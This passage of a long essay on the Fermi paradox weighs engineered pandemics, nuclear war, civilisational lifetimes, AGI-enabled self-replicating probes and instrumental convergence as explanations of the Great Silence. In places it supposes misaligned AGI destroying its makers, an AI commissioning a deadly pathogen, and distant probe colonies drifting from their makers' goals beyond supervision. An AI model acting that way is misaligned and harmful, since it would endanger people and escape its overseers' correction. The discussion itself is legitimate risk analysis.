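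Half of the remaining civilisations would disappear every 700 years. After ten such periods, about one in a thousand would remain. After eighty periods, or 56,000 years, one in 10<sup>24</sup> would remain, and 10<sup>24</sup> is Sotos's figure for the number of stars in the visible universe. A small yearly risk could therefore eliminate enough civilisations to account for the entire Great Filter in much less time than it takes to cross the galaxy.

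Sotos also gives a reason to expect the same danger everywhere. Life that evolves must pass on hereditary information, and will sometimes make errors that cause hereditary disease. An intelligent species will want to cure these diseases, and anyone who can cure them can also learn to cause them. By then, public health will probably have made the population large and dense, while starflight will still be much too difficult. Nanotechnology could be just as dangerous, but Sotos thinks a civilisation could more easily do without it. This is a better argument for a cause common to all civilisations than anyone has given for nuclear war, which requires rival powers with large arsenals.

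### How long the danger has to last

The figure of one in 10<sup>24</sup> depends on every civilisation having the same *n* and *p*, and on both staying constant. Sotos admits that they probably wouldn't stay constant in a real civilisation. He also points out that differences between people increase the danger, because one person determined to end a civilisation is enough. But differences between civilisations let more of them survive. Suppose that 99% of civilisations face a danger of 0.001 a year, and that the other 1% face a danger a thousand times smaller because they have strict controls or live in scattered groups. After 56,000 years, almost all of the cautious 1% would still exist, so nearly one civilisation in a hundred would survive instead of one in 10<sup>24</sup>.

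To act as a filter, the danger also has to last long enough. Sotos treats each settled planet as a separate civilisation, since one attack is unlikely to kill the inhabitants of all of them. The relevant period therefore runs from the arrival of dangerous biotechnology to the first settlement or machine that can survive without the home planet.

| Years for which the danger lasts | Share that survive if *np* = 0.001 | Share that survive if *np* = 0.01 |
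|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | effectively zero |
| 56,000 | 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> | effectively zero |

With Sotos's optimistic values, the gap must last almost 5,000 years for the pathogens to stop 99% of civilisations. If the danger is ten times greater, about 500 years is enough. Both are possible, but nobody knows how long a civilisation typically needs to spread.

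A civilisation might also learn to control the danger. *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence* (2008), by the astronomer Duncan Forgan, includes this possibility in its simulations of life in the galaxy. Each new civilisation passes through a "fledgling phase" in which it may destroy itself through war, plague or a botched engineering project. If it survives, it knows how to prevent such disasters and remains stable.

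Sotos replies that if biology permits a million different attacks, and each takes a year to defend against, the danger could last a million years. A cure would also have to reach billions of people before the disease did. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts more generally that humanity is in a brief "time of perils" that will end in safety. According to *Summary*, a short account of his argument, he considers three reasons for believing this, including the hope that our wisdom will catch up with our power, and finds none of them convincing. If Sotos and Thorstad are right, a civilisation that stays on one planet is probably doomed in the long run. But it could still make itself detectable by sending something durable elsewhere before it is destroyed.

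In Sotos's model, a civilisation also "ends" when it can no longer communicate between the stars, which is much easier to bring about than extinction. He says an attack need not be very deadly if it disrupts the industries a crowded planet depends on. His model is therefore mainly about the radio phase *L*. To explain the absence of visitors, the pathogen would have to kill everyone or leave too few people to recover.

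In *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015) discuss an experiment in which adding a single gene to the mousepox virus made it kill every mouse it infected, even vaccinated ones. They think a similar change to smallpox would be devastating but would probably not cause human extinction, because the disease would spread less easily as the population shrank. A virus that could also infect other species would be more dangerous.

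Isolation could save some people too. Energy Daily's *How will humans survive a global catastrophe?* (2022) reports on a study that treats China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, though neither is a small island or a bunker. Such refuges might not protect people from an attacker who wanted to kill everybody and released several diseases at once, or one that spreads for months before anyone falls ill. But that attack would take much more skill and planning, so fewer than Sotos's million people could carry it out.

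### Why survivors of a nuclear war might not rebuild

The difference between collapse and extinction matters even more for nuclear war. Kemp's *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* cites estimates that a full-scale nuclear war could cause more than five billion casualties. Even if all of them died, about three billion people would remain. A disaster that killed 99.99% of today's population would leave around 800,000.

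Economic disruption may be a bigger problem for survivors than their small number. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) explains that a modern economy depends on many kinds of capital that people have carefully matched to each other. When a disaster disrupts that matching and discourages cooperation, output can fall by much more than the direct damage. He also finds that the severity of wars seems to follow a power law, which means that very large wars are rare, but less rare than ordinary wars would suggest. Most of the expected harm from war comes from extreme cases that would kill most people on Earth.

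*Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe* emphasises that survivors of such a war might live in small communities cut off from all trade. Each community would have to feed itself and rebuild alone. Much technical knowledge would disappear with the people who used it. Survivors might also lack the rich ores and easily reached fuels that their ancestors used to industrialise, although they would have the refined metal in ruined cities.

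These obstacles could delay recovery for a very long time. But a delay of 10,000 years, about as long as humans have farmed, hardly matters in a galaxy ten billion years old. War explains the absence of visitors only if survivors never rebuild or keep destroying their civilization until they die out.

Repeated collapse is a weaker filter than it seems, because each recovery gives the civilisation another chance to spread. Suppose that in every cycle of collapse and recovery, a civilisation has a 10% chance of spreading to other stars and a 1% chance of extinction. The cycle repeats until one of these happens, so the civilisation has a ten in eleven chance of eventually spreading. For only 1% of civilisations to spread, extinction would have to be 99 times as likely as spreading in each cycle.

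### Simulated collapses and recoveries

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated such cycles for ten possible futures of humanity over the next 1,000 years. They ran each future 200 times with slightly different settings. In each simulated year, technology advances and resources decline. The civilisation collapses when its resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology, lies dormant for a fixed number of years, and starts again with a fraction of its original resources.

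They measured the duty cycle, which is the share of the 1,000 years in which the civilisation is active. Seven of the futures show how widely the results varied:

| Future | Kind of society | Average number of collapses | Duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | Stable and egalitarian, with abundant resources | 0 | 1.00 |
| Out of Eden | In harmony with nature and machines | 0 | 1.00 |
| Transhumanism | Post-biological | None in about two-thirds of runs | 0.99 |
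| Deus Ex Machina | Expanding its technology aggressively | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Ouroboros | Growing and collapsing in turn | 2 | 0.87 |
| Restoration | Rebuilding after an earlier collapse | 7.5 | 0.57 |
| Living with the Land | Low-impact, with scarce resources | 6.6 | 0.38 |

An authoritarian society called "Big Brother is Watching" collapsed almost ten times on average. In most of the futures that collapsed, the results depended mainly on how fast the society used up its resources and how much it later recovered. In "Sword of Damocles", a society with dangerous technology, the results depended most on the yearly chance of disaster.

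We can learn little from these numbers about whether real survivors would rebuild, because the simulation assumes that they do. The resources return after the dormant period however severe the disaster. Blanco and colleagues include AI misalignment among the random disasters, so even that ends in recovery. They also chose the settings to suit a story about each society, and say that they did not base the values for collapse and recovery on observation.

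They suggest that low duty cycles could help explain the Great Silence, since a civilisation that is active only part of the time is harder to detect. But the effect is small, because a duty cycle of 0.38 reduces the number of civilisations transmitting at any moment by less than a factor of three. If Prantzos's optimistic estimate gives a thousand transmitters, 380 would remain. The simulation also has no interstellar travel, so it does not address the absence of visitors.

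### Looking for the ruins

If many civilisations have destroyed themselves, astronomers might find traces of the destruction. Stevens and colleagues worked out what a distant observer could see of several disasters on a planet like Earth.

A nuclear war begins with a flash of gamma rays. If humanity set off all its weapons at once, the flash would look as bright as a nearby gamma-ray burst only to an observer within about eight times the distance between the Earth and the sun. For us to notice such a flash outside the solar system, the weapons would have to release at least a billion times more energy. The fallout might be easier to detect. Radiation would make oxygen high in the atmosphere glow green, perhaps ten times more brightly than usual, and the explosions would damage the ozone layer. These signs would last for up to five years, and dust from the war might hide them. An asteroid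 impact can also fill an atmosphere with dust, so astronomers would need to catch several signs in quick succession to tell a war from an impact.

After an engineered pandemic, decaying bodies would release gases that form ethane. If only the intelligent species died, the ethane would disappear in about a year. If the disease killed all animals, the gases might remain detectable for around 30 years. Industrial pollution can last much longer, and some chlorofluorocarbons (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) could remain detectable for up to 100,000 years. But a planet with only the long-lived ones might belong to a civilisation that had died or to one that had banned these gases.

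The short-lived traces would be easy to miss. Garrett's optimistic values imply one new civilisation in the galaxy per century. If every one of them ended in nuclear war, and the signs lasted five years, there would be a 5% chance that any planet in the galaxy was showing them at a given moment. If each left pollution that lasted 100,000 years, about 1,000 planets would be showing it. Finding none after a thorough search would be evidence against the theory, but astronomers have not yet made such a search. War and pandemics therefore fit the lack of detected civilisations well, partly because they would leave few detectable traces.

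### The 5,000-year bound

Another approach is to infer how long civilisations last from the lack of contact with them. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) assume that the galaxy has a million habitable planets like Earth, and that each produces one technological civilisation in the five billion years it supports life. A new civilisation then appears every 5,000 years on average. If civilisations typically lasted longer, more than one would usually exist at the same time. Rahvar and Rouhani take the lack of contact to mean that no more than one does, so they conclude that the typical lifetime is at most about 5,000 years.

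They present this as an upper bound under their most optimistic assumptions, not a prediction. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of civilisations. They consider 100,000 to ten million habitable planets plausible, which would put the bound at 50,000 years for the lowest number and 500 years for the highest. If only one planet in a hundred produced a civilisation, the original bound of 5,000 years would become 500,000.

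The bound is also weaker than it looks, because several civilisations could exist now without our knowing. Rahvar and Rouhani calculate that if two existed at a time, a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 200,000 years to travel between them. They accept that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are consistent with the paradox.

They think radio could tighten the limit, but they wrongly assume that any signal sent from within the galaxy over the past 100,000 years should be reaching us now. We see a star 50,000 light years away only as it was 50,000 years ago. If its inhabitants transmitted for a thousand years and stopped 60,000 years ago, their signals have already passed us. If they started 20,000 years ago, their signals have not arrived.

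Like Garrett's 200 years, a typical lifetime of 5,000 years would not explain the absence of visitors. It implies 200,000 civilisations over the last billion years. With the same one in ten chance of expanding and getting noticed, we would expect more than one sighting unless at most one in 20,000 of them left a lasting successor. Rahvar and Rouhani list war, pandemics and AI among the possible causes of death, but a short average lifetime does not show that any of these is that close to universal.

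### How AI changes these dangers

AI could increase the danger from both engineered pandemics and nuclear war. An AI that helped people to design and produce pathogens would raise Sotos's *n*, because more people would have the means to end civilisation. Sotos also counts machines with such means towards *n*. AI could increase the risk of nuclear war by shortening the time for decisions, as Garrett fears, or by leading a government to attack before a rival gained an overwhelming advantage from AI.

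Disasters can also combine. *Combination existential risks* (Brennan, 2019) describes a nuclear war that reduces the population before a pandemic makes things worse, and a misaligned AI that commissions a laboratory to make a deadly pathogen. Such combinations can make a collapse more likely to end in extinction, because the second disaster strikes when people are least able to isolate themselves or develop a vaccine.

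But AI could also reduce these dangers. Sotos counts people as a threat only if defences would not stop them, so AI could lower *n* by speeding up outbreak detection and vaccine production. He doubts that anything short of perfect surveillance could reduce *p* to zero. A superintelligence might be able to provide such surveillance, though it would do terrible harm to privacy. It might also help governments verify treaties, or it might take control of the weapons itself.

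It is therefore misleading to treat each new technology as a separate gamble. Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where some ball may destroy the civilisation that draws it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that if the draws are independent, no invention can protect against a later one. That assumption is clearly unrealistic for vaccines, and may be even more so for AGI.

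The total risk depends on both the risk per year and how many years it lasts. Suppose that AI makes engineered pandemics ten times more likely each year, but also ends the dangerous period after 100 years instead of 1,000. The two effects cancel out, and 37% of civilisations survive either way. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* similarly examines whether the total risk to humanity would be lower if superintelligence came sooner or later. An early superintelligence leaves less time for war and pandemics but may give its developers less time to make it safe.

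### Which comes first

Whether a disaster comes before or after AGI matters for the Fermi paradox because AGI changes what the disaster leaves behind. If everyone dies in a war before any machine can maintain itself, the planet falls silent for good, but if they die afterwards, the machines may carry on. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) places the turning point at the same stage, arguing that once a civilisation has AI and autonomous industry, it is hard to explain why it would not send out at least some quiet probes.

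Let *q* be the chance that war or a pandemic ends a civilisation before it has self-maintaining machines. As before, *d* is the chance that AGI destroys its makers and *m* is the chance that the machines last when it does. Then the chance of a lasting successor is

$$s = (1 - q) \times [(1 - d) + d \times m]$$

With 1,000 civilisations, a *d* of 99% and an *m* of 90%, the expected number of sightings was 90, assuming a tenth of lasting successors both expand and get noticed. If war or pandemics first end half of the civilisations, the expected number falls to 45. If they end 99%, it falls to 0.9, and the empty sky is no longer surprising. Hostile AGI may be just as deadly in both cases, but in the second, few civilisations live long enough to build it.

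In *When two existential risks are better than one*, the economist James Miller (2018) describes the Great Filter and unfriendly AGI as anti-correlated, and uses Bayesian models in which humanity faces at most one of them. He concludes that convincing evidence for both should possibly make us more optimistic than evidence for only one. For example, suppose we either judge danger accurately or are so nervous that everything looks deadly. If only one of the two dangers looks deadly, our judgement may well be accurate. If both do, we know we are wrong about at least one of them, so we have less reason to trust our judgement about the other.

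For war and pandemics to be the filter, nearly all the destruction they cause must happen before self-maintaining machines arrive. Suppose a civilisation takes 100 years to build such machines after it first has the means to destroy itself. Stopping 99% of civilisations would then require a risk of destruction of about 4.6% a year, or a median survival time of 15 years. At that level of risk, humanity would have had only a 2.5% chance of surviving its roughly 80 years with nuclear weapons. Its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only survivors can observe such a record. But the nuclear risk would also have to be this high on almost every other planet with a civilisation, whatever its politics.

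Engineered pathogens could reach the same level if a million people could make them and each had about a one in 22 million chance per year of ending civilisation. That chance is 46 times Sotos's optimistic figure, but still tiny. It is harder to justify assuming that so many people would have the means while machines still depended on their makers, and that the first attack would leave nobody able to rebuild.

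## How AGI changes the cost and speed of spreading between stars

If machines can run an industry at home on their own, they might also be able to build one at another star. That would raise *x*, the chance that a lasting successor expands. A successor needs both the ability and the wish to expand, and AGI improves the ability mainly by removing the need for a crew.

Hart imagined living settlers whose colonies would send out their own ships. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, he assumed that the ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and calculated that settlement would spread across the galaxy in 650,000 years without stopping. His upper limit of two million years allows for pauses while each colony builds new ships, so even living settlers would have had plenty of time to cross the galaxy.

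The hard part is keeping the settlers alive. At Hart's speed, a journey of ten light years takes a century, so most of those who arrive will have been born on board. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a preprint by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev, lists what such a colony needs, including life support, medicine, heavy shielding and some form of government. According to *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a ship with several human couples and an onboard factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. Hanson thought humanity could nearly build slow ships of this kind already if it were rich enough, so expansion may not require AGI.

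A machine can switch itself off for the journey. It can also be small and cheap enough that its makers could send 100 and lose 99, a loss rate nobody would accept with settlers on board. On arrival it needs only energy and a source of raw materials, such as an asteroid.

Tipler's self-replicating probes would also save most of the cost. He argued that the makers need to build only a few, which would then spread "with no further expense to the original species" (quoted in *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* on the website Centauri Dreams, 2026). He allowed 300 million years for them to fill the galaxy, about 3% of its age. If every probe builds two more, the 37th generation alone outnumbers the galaxy's hundred billion stars.

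AGI could speed up the spread between stars by shortening the time probes spend copying themselves at each stop. In 1980, Freitas designed a self-replicating probe that would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it collected fuel slowly. Suppose such probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light in hops of ten light years. Each hop takes 100 years of flight and 500 years of building, so crossing 100,000 light years takes six million years. If better factories cut the building time to 50 years, the crossing takes 1.5 million years. Doubling the probes' speed instead would only reduce it to 5.5 million.

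### The energy for a small probe

Ivliev estimates the energy needed for a 10 kg probe that travels at 1% of the speed of light, which is 3 million metres per second:

$$\text{energy} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{mass} \times \text{speed}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times (3 \times 10^6)^2 = 4.5 \times 10^{13} \text{ joules}$$

Launching the probe would take about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, puts humanity at 0.72 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. That corresponds to about 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, so humanity uses enough energy to launch the probe every three seconds. A civilisation that used all the energy available on its planet, about 10<sup>16</sup> watts, could launch 200 of these probes every second.

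A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light covers 100,000 light years in ten million years, which is about a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

The estimate leaves out the energy a launcher wastes and the fuel for slowing down. It also assumes a speed more than 200 times that of the New Horizons spacecraft when it passed Pluto. But there is a lot of room for error. Even the 500-tonne self-copying part of Freitas's design would need less than two days of humanity's energy use to reach the same speed.

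AGI is useful here because it could solve problems aboard the probe, not because of energy. A probe ten light years away has to wait twenty years for an answer from home. It must find ores in a place nobody has studied closely, repair faults nobody predicted, and adapt its designs to the materials available. Engineers on Earth now do this kind of thinking for every spacecraft.

### Reaching other galaxies

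Armstrong and Sandberg, two researchers at Oxford, argue that a civilisation able to reach other stars could reach other galaxies too. They restrict themselves to technologies that known physics allows. They also assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task that can be done at all. The second assumption includes AGI, or something very close to it. Their plan has four stages:

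1. Design a replicator, meaning the part of a probe that copies itself, that weighs 30 grams including its AI. They point out that an acorn can weigh a single gram and still build an oak tree, which then makes more acorns.
2. Take the planet Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels, and the new collectors power further mining. Because of this feedback, the whole planet is gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four.
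3. Fire the probes from fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, so that they carry no fuel for getting up to speed. Each probe flies straight to its target galaxy without stopping at stars along the way.
4. Slow down with onboard rockets, land, build new collectors and launch more probes. Two or three rounds are enough to reach every accessible star.

In the version with fusion rockets, each probe weighs 15 tonnes at launch and travels at 80% of the speed of light. Sending two to each of the 760 million galaxies within reach would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules. The swarm turns a third of the sun's light into usable energy and the launchers lose half of that, so the launch would use six hours of the swarm's output. With 500-tonne replicators, it would use 11,400 years of output.

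This plan also makes the absence of visitors more surprising, because they could have come from much further away. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that, with probes travelling at half the speed of light, civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had launched two billion years ago. AGI could therefore increase *N* by extending the region from which expanding civilisations could have reached us, though it can't make life more common. Even if only one in a hundred of those galaxies had produced a civilisation by then, *N* would be about 26,000.

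The astronomer David Kipping has made a similar calculation for self-replicating probes. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports his finding that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now if a wave of them had started in one of every 240,000 galaxies.

### Slowing down

Stopping is the hardest step, because the probe has to carry the means of doing it. Let *β* be the probe's speed and *u* the effective speed of its rocket exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light. The standard rocket equation, adjusted for relativity, then gives

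$$\frac{\text{mass at launch}}{\text{mass after stopping}} = \exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}\beta}{u}\right)$$

At low speeds, artanh *β* is almost the same as *β*. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate *u* as 0.57 for rockets powered by antimatter, 0.084 for fusion and 0.040 for fission. The table shows how much a probe must weigh at launch to bring a 30-gram replicator to a stop. The last three rows are Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations, and the first two come from applying the same formula to slower probes.

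| Speed (share of light speed) | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 g | 34 g | 39 g |
| 10% | 36 g | 99 g | 380 g |
| 50% | 79 g | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% | 210 g | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | more than Jupiter |

Nobody could build a nine-gram fission engine, but the mass ratios are the same for larger craft. At 1% of the speed of light, the fuel and engine needed to stop add less than a third to the probe's mass. Slowing down is therefore a serious obstacle to fast travel between galaxies but a fairly minor one to slow expansion within ours.

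Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of their design. Halving the speed of the fission exhaust would square the mass ratio, and the 31-tonne probe would weigh over 30 million tonnes. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of dust could destroy a probe, so they would send 40 to each galaxy. That number grows exponentially with the density of the dust. With ten times as much dust, their formula gives about 700 trillion probes for each of the most distant galaxies. But they ignore shields and easier ways to brake, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field. Their case is much stronger for travel within the Milky Way, where probes can go slowly.

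### Ivliev's threshold

AGI would not give a civilisation all this immediately. Ivliev places the decisive threshold later, when it has an industry away from its home planet that AI can run, repair and extend. He calls this "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry" and lists six capabilities that it requires:

- AI that can plan and manage operations over long periods without constant supervision
- robots that can build, maintain and scavenge, and partly repair themselves
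- processing of local ice, metals and rock into supplies
- manufacture of at least some critical parts, including computer parts, away from the planet
- computers and archives that work for centuries on local energy
- launchers that give probes a reasonable chance of reaching nearby stars

AGI would directly supply the first and help develop the others. Humanity has robotic probes and has shown on a small scale that it can make supplies from local materials, but it has nothing in space that can maintain itself without deliveries from Earth. Ivliev guesses that we are 50 to 200 years from the threshold, but says nobody can predict this with confidence.

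If he is right, a civilisation could have AGI for decades or even a century or more and still be confined to one planetary system. War and engineered pandemics could strike during that time. With a 1% risk of destruction per year, 61% of civilisations would survive 50 years, but only 13% would survive 200.

Ivliev argues that such a civilisation would send out probes because they are cheap, but his definition of the civilisation already includes the ability to launch them, so he partly assumes the low cost. His requirement that computers last for centuries also looks too weak. At 1% of the speed of light, a probe needs 420 years to reach the nearest star and 10,000 years to travel 100 light years. A computer that lasts for centuries would therefore be enough for only the closest stars, unless the probe goes faster or can repair itself on the way.

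### Whether the spread would stall

Expansion could also stop before it reaches us. In *The Fermi Paradox*, Landis (1998) uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through porous material. In his model, ships have a limited range, and some colonies never send any out. If too few colonies send out ships, the spread stops. If slightly more do, it continues but leaves some regions unsettled, and Earth could be in one of them.

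Whether the spread continues depends heavily on how far ships can travel. If stars are scattered at random, it can continue indefinitely only if each colony has, on average, more than about 2.7 neighbours within range that will launch ships in turn. Ivliev counts about 10,000 target stars within 100 light years, which implies about ten within ten light years. More than a quarter of colonies would therefore have to launch ships if the range were ten light years, but three in 10,000 would be enough if it were 100. At the longer range, if one in a hundred colonies launched ships, an average star would have a hundred of them within range, so gaps in settlement would be extremely rare.

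AGI therefore greatly weakens this explanation if machines can survive long journeys. Living settlers may be limited to the nearest few stars, but a dormant probe that can last 1,000 years can probably be improved to last 10,000.

Landis's gaps also depend on colonies making different choices. Copies of one AI with the same goals might all make the same choice, in which case the spread would either continue everywhere or stop close to home. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches leave even less room for differences to develop, because they take only two or three rounds. The original decision to expand or stay at home therefore matters much more for such machines than the later decisions of individual colonies.

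### Whether technology levels off

Corbet, an astronomer at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, proposes that technology stops advancing at a level not far above ours. Civilisations at this plateau may be well ahead of us, but they would never make another leap as large as harnessing electricity. As signs of a slowdown, he cites the slower improvement of computer chips, the fall in US energy use per person since 1979, and research finding that scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive. If AI did cause a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress, he expects it to affect the virtual world far more than the physical one.

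A few decades of slower progress on one planet are weak evidence of a permanent limit. But as Corbet points out, a limit set by the laws of physics would apply to every civilisation. His theory would then have a common cause, which an explanation based on war lacks. AGI could help a civilisation reach such a limit sooner, but not change it.

But slow expansion needs no new physics. Corbet himself mentions Project Daedalus, a study of a fusion rocket that might reach 12% of the speed of light. In his model, probes spreading at just 0.1% of the speed of light could still cross the galaxy in 100 million years, or 1% of its age.

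His explorers instead stop because they learn little from meeting another civilisation once they have met enough with similar technology, and because they fear what a huge number of intelligent probes might become. In one example, the galaxy contains 100,000 civilisations, and each loses interest after meeting 100 others. This takes about 1.9 million years, by which time each civilisation's probes have travelled 1,800 light years.

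This would still bring visitors to the solar system. If every civilisation explored until it had met 100 others, an average place in the galaxy would lie within range of about 100 explorers. Corbet expects the first explorers in a region to put the others in contact, so there may be far fewer than 100 waves of exploration, but one would be enough to reach the solar system. He also expects few probes if civilisations can already detect each other's stray radio signals. In either case, the explanation depends on what civilisations choose to do, and the plateau does little to prevent them from exploring.

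### Whether machines can copy themselves

Nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself, including its computer, from raw materials. A commenter on Centauri Dreams doubts that anyone can, and adds that faults might build up as copies make further copies. But the engineer Alex Ellery concludes that self-replicating machines are feasible, because his group has 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print the circuits of a neural network, a type of AI, using materials he expects to find around every star.

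Living things show that self-copying is physically possible, but they start in an environment that suits them. A probe would have to make working computer chips from bare rock. AGI could probably help by designing simpler computers, finding faults and checking each copy against the original plans, but the necessary factories still might not fit into a spacecraft.

Ivliev says that full self-replication isn't necessary. In his example, a civilisation launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, and each one that succeeds builds two or three more. Within a few million years there are between a million and a billion probes. But growing that much from 10,000 takes between four and seventeen generations, and every new probe needs a computer. If the probes rely on chips from home, the growth ends when the chips run out. Partial replication can therefore extend the first few steps of an expansion,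 but the expansion can't continue indefinitely unless the machines can make all their essential parts.

If self-copying machines are impossible, no civilisation's machines could settle the galaxy, with or without AGI, but they might still visit it. A civilisation with 10<sup>16</sup> watts of power could send a 10 kg probe to each of the galaxy's hundred billion stars using about 14 years of its energy, without any probe copying itself. Most probes would have to survive journeys of hundreds of thousands or millions of years. Any that reached the solar system and then broke down would be very hard for us to find.

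## Whether civilisations run by machines would choose to expand

Even if probes take few resources to build, they will fill a galaxy only if somebody decides to send them. AGI may leave that decision to machines, whose goals could differ from those of any living species, so *x* depends on those goals. The usual reason for expecting them to expand comes from work on the dangers of AI. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. In 2012 Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bailey uses.

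A machine whose goal is to prove theorems can use more energy to run more computers, and one whose goal is to make people happy can use it to support more people. Both will fail if they are destroyed, so both have a reason to keep copies of themselves in several places. Spreading among the galaxy's hundred billion stars would give them more energy and make it less likely that a single disaster destroys every copy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, think nearly all goals give a civilisation these reasons to expand. Even a civilisation that values actions for their own sake needs resources to perform them.

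### What the argument assumes

This argument applies to a machine only if its goal meets several conditions. The goal has to concern the distant future, because a system whose goal covers only the next century gains nothing from a probe that arrives in 10,000 years. Distant places also have to be useful for achieving the goal. A civilisation that values happiness wherever it occurs gains from every galaxy it settles, but, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, one that values only knowledge shared among all its members gains much less from places too remote to stay in contact with.

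The most important condition for expansion is that the machine's goal cannot be fully met at home. A machine could still have reason to expand even if each extra star were worth less than the one before. If each doubling of its resources added the same amount of value, the galaxy would still offer about 37 doublings, a large gain for launching a few probes. This reason to expand disappears only if returns fall to almost nothing, as they might for a machine whose only goal is to keep one planet's population comfortable. Even that machine may expand to protect itself against disasters, because it would still have a reason to survive.

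### When a backup is worth sending

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev argues that the wish to survive is enough to send probes to other stars. He compares the benefit of backups with their cost, and considers them rational when

$$pV > c$$

- *p* is the chance, per billion years, of a local disaster that would end the civilisation or set it back to the beginning if it had no backup outside its own planetary system. (Sotos's *p* was a different quantity.)
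- *V* is the value that the civilisation places on its survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage.
- *c* is the cost of the backup programme, as a share of the civilisation's total energy budget.

Comparing *pV* with *c* requires a common unit, which Ivliev does not specify. *V* could be measured as the share of its energy budget that a civilisation would give up to be sure of surviving, with 1 meaning all of it. Launching one of his 10 kg probes every year would use about a seven-billionth of the energy of a civilisation with 10<sup>16</sup> watts, and that fraction is *c*. If *V* is 1 and *p* is 1%, then *pV* is 0.01, or seventy million times *c*. The programme would be worthwhile even if *c* were a million times higher.

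But a backup might fail, and it might also do harm. Let *b* be the chance that a backup works when the civilisation needs it, and let *r* be the chance, per billion years, that the backup programme itself destroys the civilisation. The condition then becomes

$$(pb - r)V > c$$

When *c* is close to zero, the decision depends almost entirely on whether *pb* is greater than *r*. Caring more about survival doesn't strengthen the case for expansion, because it increases the fear of the probes as much as the wish for backups. If *p* is 1% and a backup works one time in ten (*b* = 10%), *pb* is 0.1%. A 0.2% chance that the probes' descendants return as enemies (*r*) would make the programme irrational even if *c* were zero.

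Those descendants could become rivals because nobody at home can supervise them. A colony at another star has its own factories, and instructions take years to reach it. Its machines may change their goals by accident, or decide that their makers' instructions no longer suit them. A civilisation could avoid much of this risk by keeping its backups at the edge of its own planetary system, where messages take hours instead of years. Those backups would survive most wars and plagues on the home planet, so *p* should include only disasters that destroy the whole system.

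The home star will eventually die, which makes *p* very high for any civilisation that stays long enough. But a civilisation could solve that problem by moving to a neighbouring star, without filling the galaxy.

A civilisation that expands only to survive would also stop long before it had settled every star. Suppose that each backup has a 10% chance of being lost over a billion years, and that the losses are independent. With ten backups, the chance of losing all of them is one in ten billion. That is less than *c*, so a civilisation with a *V* of 1 has no reason to add another. If it valued its survival a million times more, it would need only six more backups. It could find enough sites among the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light years of its home, without coming near us.

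The other motives he suggests for expansion include preserving living species, adding spare computers and keeping future options open. Scientific curiosity is the most likely to bring visitors. The sixteenth planet with life may be as interesting as the first, even though a sixteenth backup is nearly worthless. A curious civilisation could therefore have a reason to visit every star, unless it lost interest after seeing enough of them, as Corbet's explorers do.

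### Machines without human motives

The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio question whether machines would have any urge to expand. In their Scientific American article *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they suggest that living brains are close to their physical limits and that machines may overtake humans within a century or two. If the same happens elsewhere, most alien intelligences should be machines, which could last for billions of years.

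This would seem to make the Fermi paradox worse, but Rees and Livio think the effect is not serious. We imagine aliens as aggressive and expansionist because natural selection favoured similar traits in living things. Machines would not have evolved by natural selection, so they need not share these traits and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives".

Instrumental convergence does not depend on a living creature's urge to spread, which a machine may well lack. A contemplative machine that wanted to think for as long as possible would still have a use for energy and backups. Rees and Livio also expect that we will be unable to understand alien machines' motives, which is a reason to doubt any prediction that nearly all of them will stay at home.

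Natural selection could also start again among the machines. It requires only that things copy themselves, that the copies differ, and that some differences lead to more copies. If a thousand contemplative machines never copied themselves and the lineage of one other machine doubled every million years, that lineage would have over a hundred billion members after 37 million years and vastly outnumber the rest. A civilisation could prevent this by making no copies, or only perfect ones, but it would have to maintain that rule for as long as it lasted.

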